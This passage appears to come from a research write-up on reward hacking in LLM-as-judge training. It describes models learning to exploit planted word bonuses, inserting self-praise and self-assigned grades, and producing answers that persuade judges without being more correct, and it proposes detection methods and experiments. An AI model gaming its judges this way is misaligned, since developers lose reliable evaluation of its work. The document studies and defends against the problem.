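With the bonus, the model ended up worse than it had been before training. It exploited a bonus for particular words much sooner, after 116 and 91 steps, but it never learned to exploit two of the eight planted bonuses. On the instruction-following data, self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers early in training, so the ordinary part of the reward may have discouraged it for a while.

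The experiment shows that a model can learn to praise itself when the reward favours it, but not whether ordinary judges reward self-praise, or by how much. The bonus was also large, since an ordinary score above 0.5 counted as a success. A smaller bonus would probably take longer to exploit, although dividing by the standard deviation would magnify it whenever the answers were otherwise equal.

A capable judge may not be safe either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that even Llama-3.1-8B could learn patterns that misled GPT-4.1. The simplest defence is to delete self-assigned grades from the answer before the judge reads it. Wang, Shi and colleagues also had the judge in their final evaluation quote the text supporting each verdict about content, then checked that the quotations were in the answer.

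Developers can look for this problem during training. *Rubric Dropout* describes grading the model's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family, to see whether the gap between their scores grows. A fixed anchor shifts one judge's scores by a constant, so it doesn't change the trend. A self-assigned grade that appears in more and more answers should widen the gap, unless the second judge is just as easily influenced.

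The two judges should probably not see all the same material. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which a judge with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. Most of the rubric's points rewarded the presence of particular content, whatever else the answer got wrong, so anchoring was not the cause.

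### Revision loops and shared context

A model can also adapt to a judge without training, by revising its work in response to scores and comments. In Pan and colleagues' essay loop, the judge that could see the history inflated its scores, while a copy without the history did not. They call this reward hacking, meaning that the score improves but the quality it is supposed to measure does not, and they suggest that shared context causes it. The same model played author and judge, and as their inputs became more alike, both may have misread the rubric in the same way.

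The evidence for shared context is suggestive but weak. The inflation was statistically significant only when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds. That doesn't establish that the two conditions differ, which would require comparing them directly, and each setting had only 23 essays.

Anchoring on earlier scores can't explain why the scores rose, but it might help explain why they stayed high. In one example with GPT-3.5, the judge's marks on the separate criteria averaged 5.8 for the original essay and 7.6, 8.6 and 8.0 for the next three versions. Once the judge could see marks around 8, a pull toward them could have kept the later ones high. Across the essays, human scores fell in the last round while the judge's levelled off.

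The judge in this example also repeated several sentences from its earlier comments almost word for word, so it may have been copying its old verdicts instead of reading the essay afresh. Rerunning the loop with the drafts and comments but without the old scores would show how much the scores contributed.

A later experiment shows that scores can become inflated without any history. In Zhou (2026), *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each school mathematics question, judged each one separately, and then trained on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. The share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its accuracy low. In a test with reasoning, the gap between accepted and correct answers was only 9 percentage points.

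In Zhou's experiment, judges that had taken no part in the training were misled too. A Llama judge went from accepting 48% of wrong answers to accepting 57%, and a Gemma judge went from 76% to 92%. The training had made the answers themselves more misleading, whereas in Pan and colleagues' loop the history had misled the judge. Regrading the final answers with a judge that has seen no history is an easy way to tell these two problems apart.

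### The training run that is missing

No published training run seems to have changed only a score visible to the judge. Zhou's experiment comes closest to varying what the judge saw. In one version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and the reward depended on whether the two answers matched. None of about 380 wrong answers passed, whereas the ordinary judge came to accept 89% of them. Zhou describes the ordinary judge as anchored on the answer, not on a score. The version that hid the answer also replaced judgment with exact matching, so it can't show what hiding a score would do.

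Yu and colleagues also limit the information they give their judges. They withhold the correct value from the model that extracts a value from an answer, because the model might copy it. They found in audits that this design, together with automatic checks, reduced undeserved credit for failed answers. Leaving earlier scores out of the judge's prompt would follow the same principle.

As a useful first step, researchers could test without training a model how well shared anchors cancel. They could sample eight answers to each of 200 questions and grade each group with no earlier score, with a low earlier score shared by the whole group, and with a high shared one. They would then compare the advantages across the three conditions. Grading again without an anchor would show how much the advantages change by chance.

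The training experiment could then start five copies of one small model from the same point and use the same judge and questions for each. The predictions in the table follow from the reward rule.

| What the judge sees besides the answer | Prediction |
|---|---|
| No score | Baseline |
| One random earlier score, shared by the whole group | Almost the same as the baseline |
| A different random earlier score for each answer | Slower learning |
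| A grade that the model must give its own answer | Self-assigned grades rise toward the maximum, and quality lags behind the baseline |
| No score, because the trainer deletes the self-assigned grade | No steady rise in self-assigned grades |

People, or an automatic check that ignores the added numbers, would have to measure the quality of the final answers. Each version would also need several runs, because a single run could easily give the wrong result. When Zhou repeated the ordinary training with a Gemma model, the scores became inflated in only three of five runs. The runs should last well beyond 500 steps, because the model in the planted-bonus experiment took more than 450 to start exploiting self-praise.
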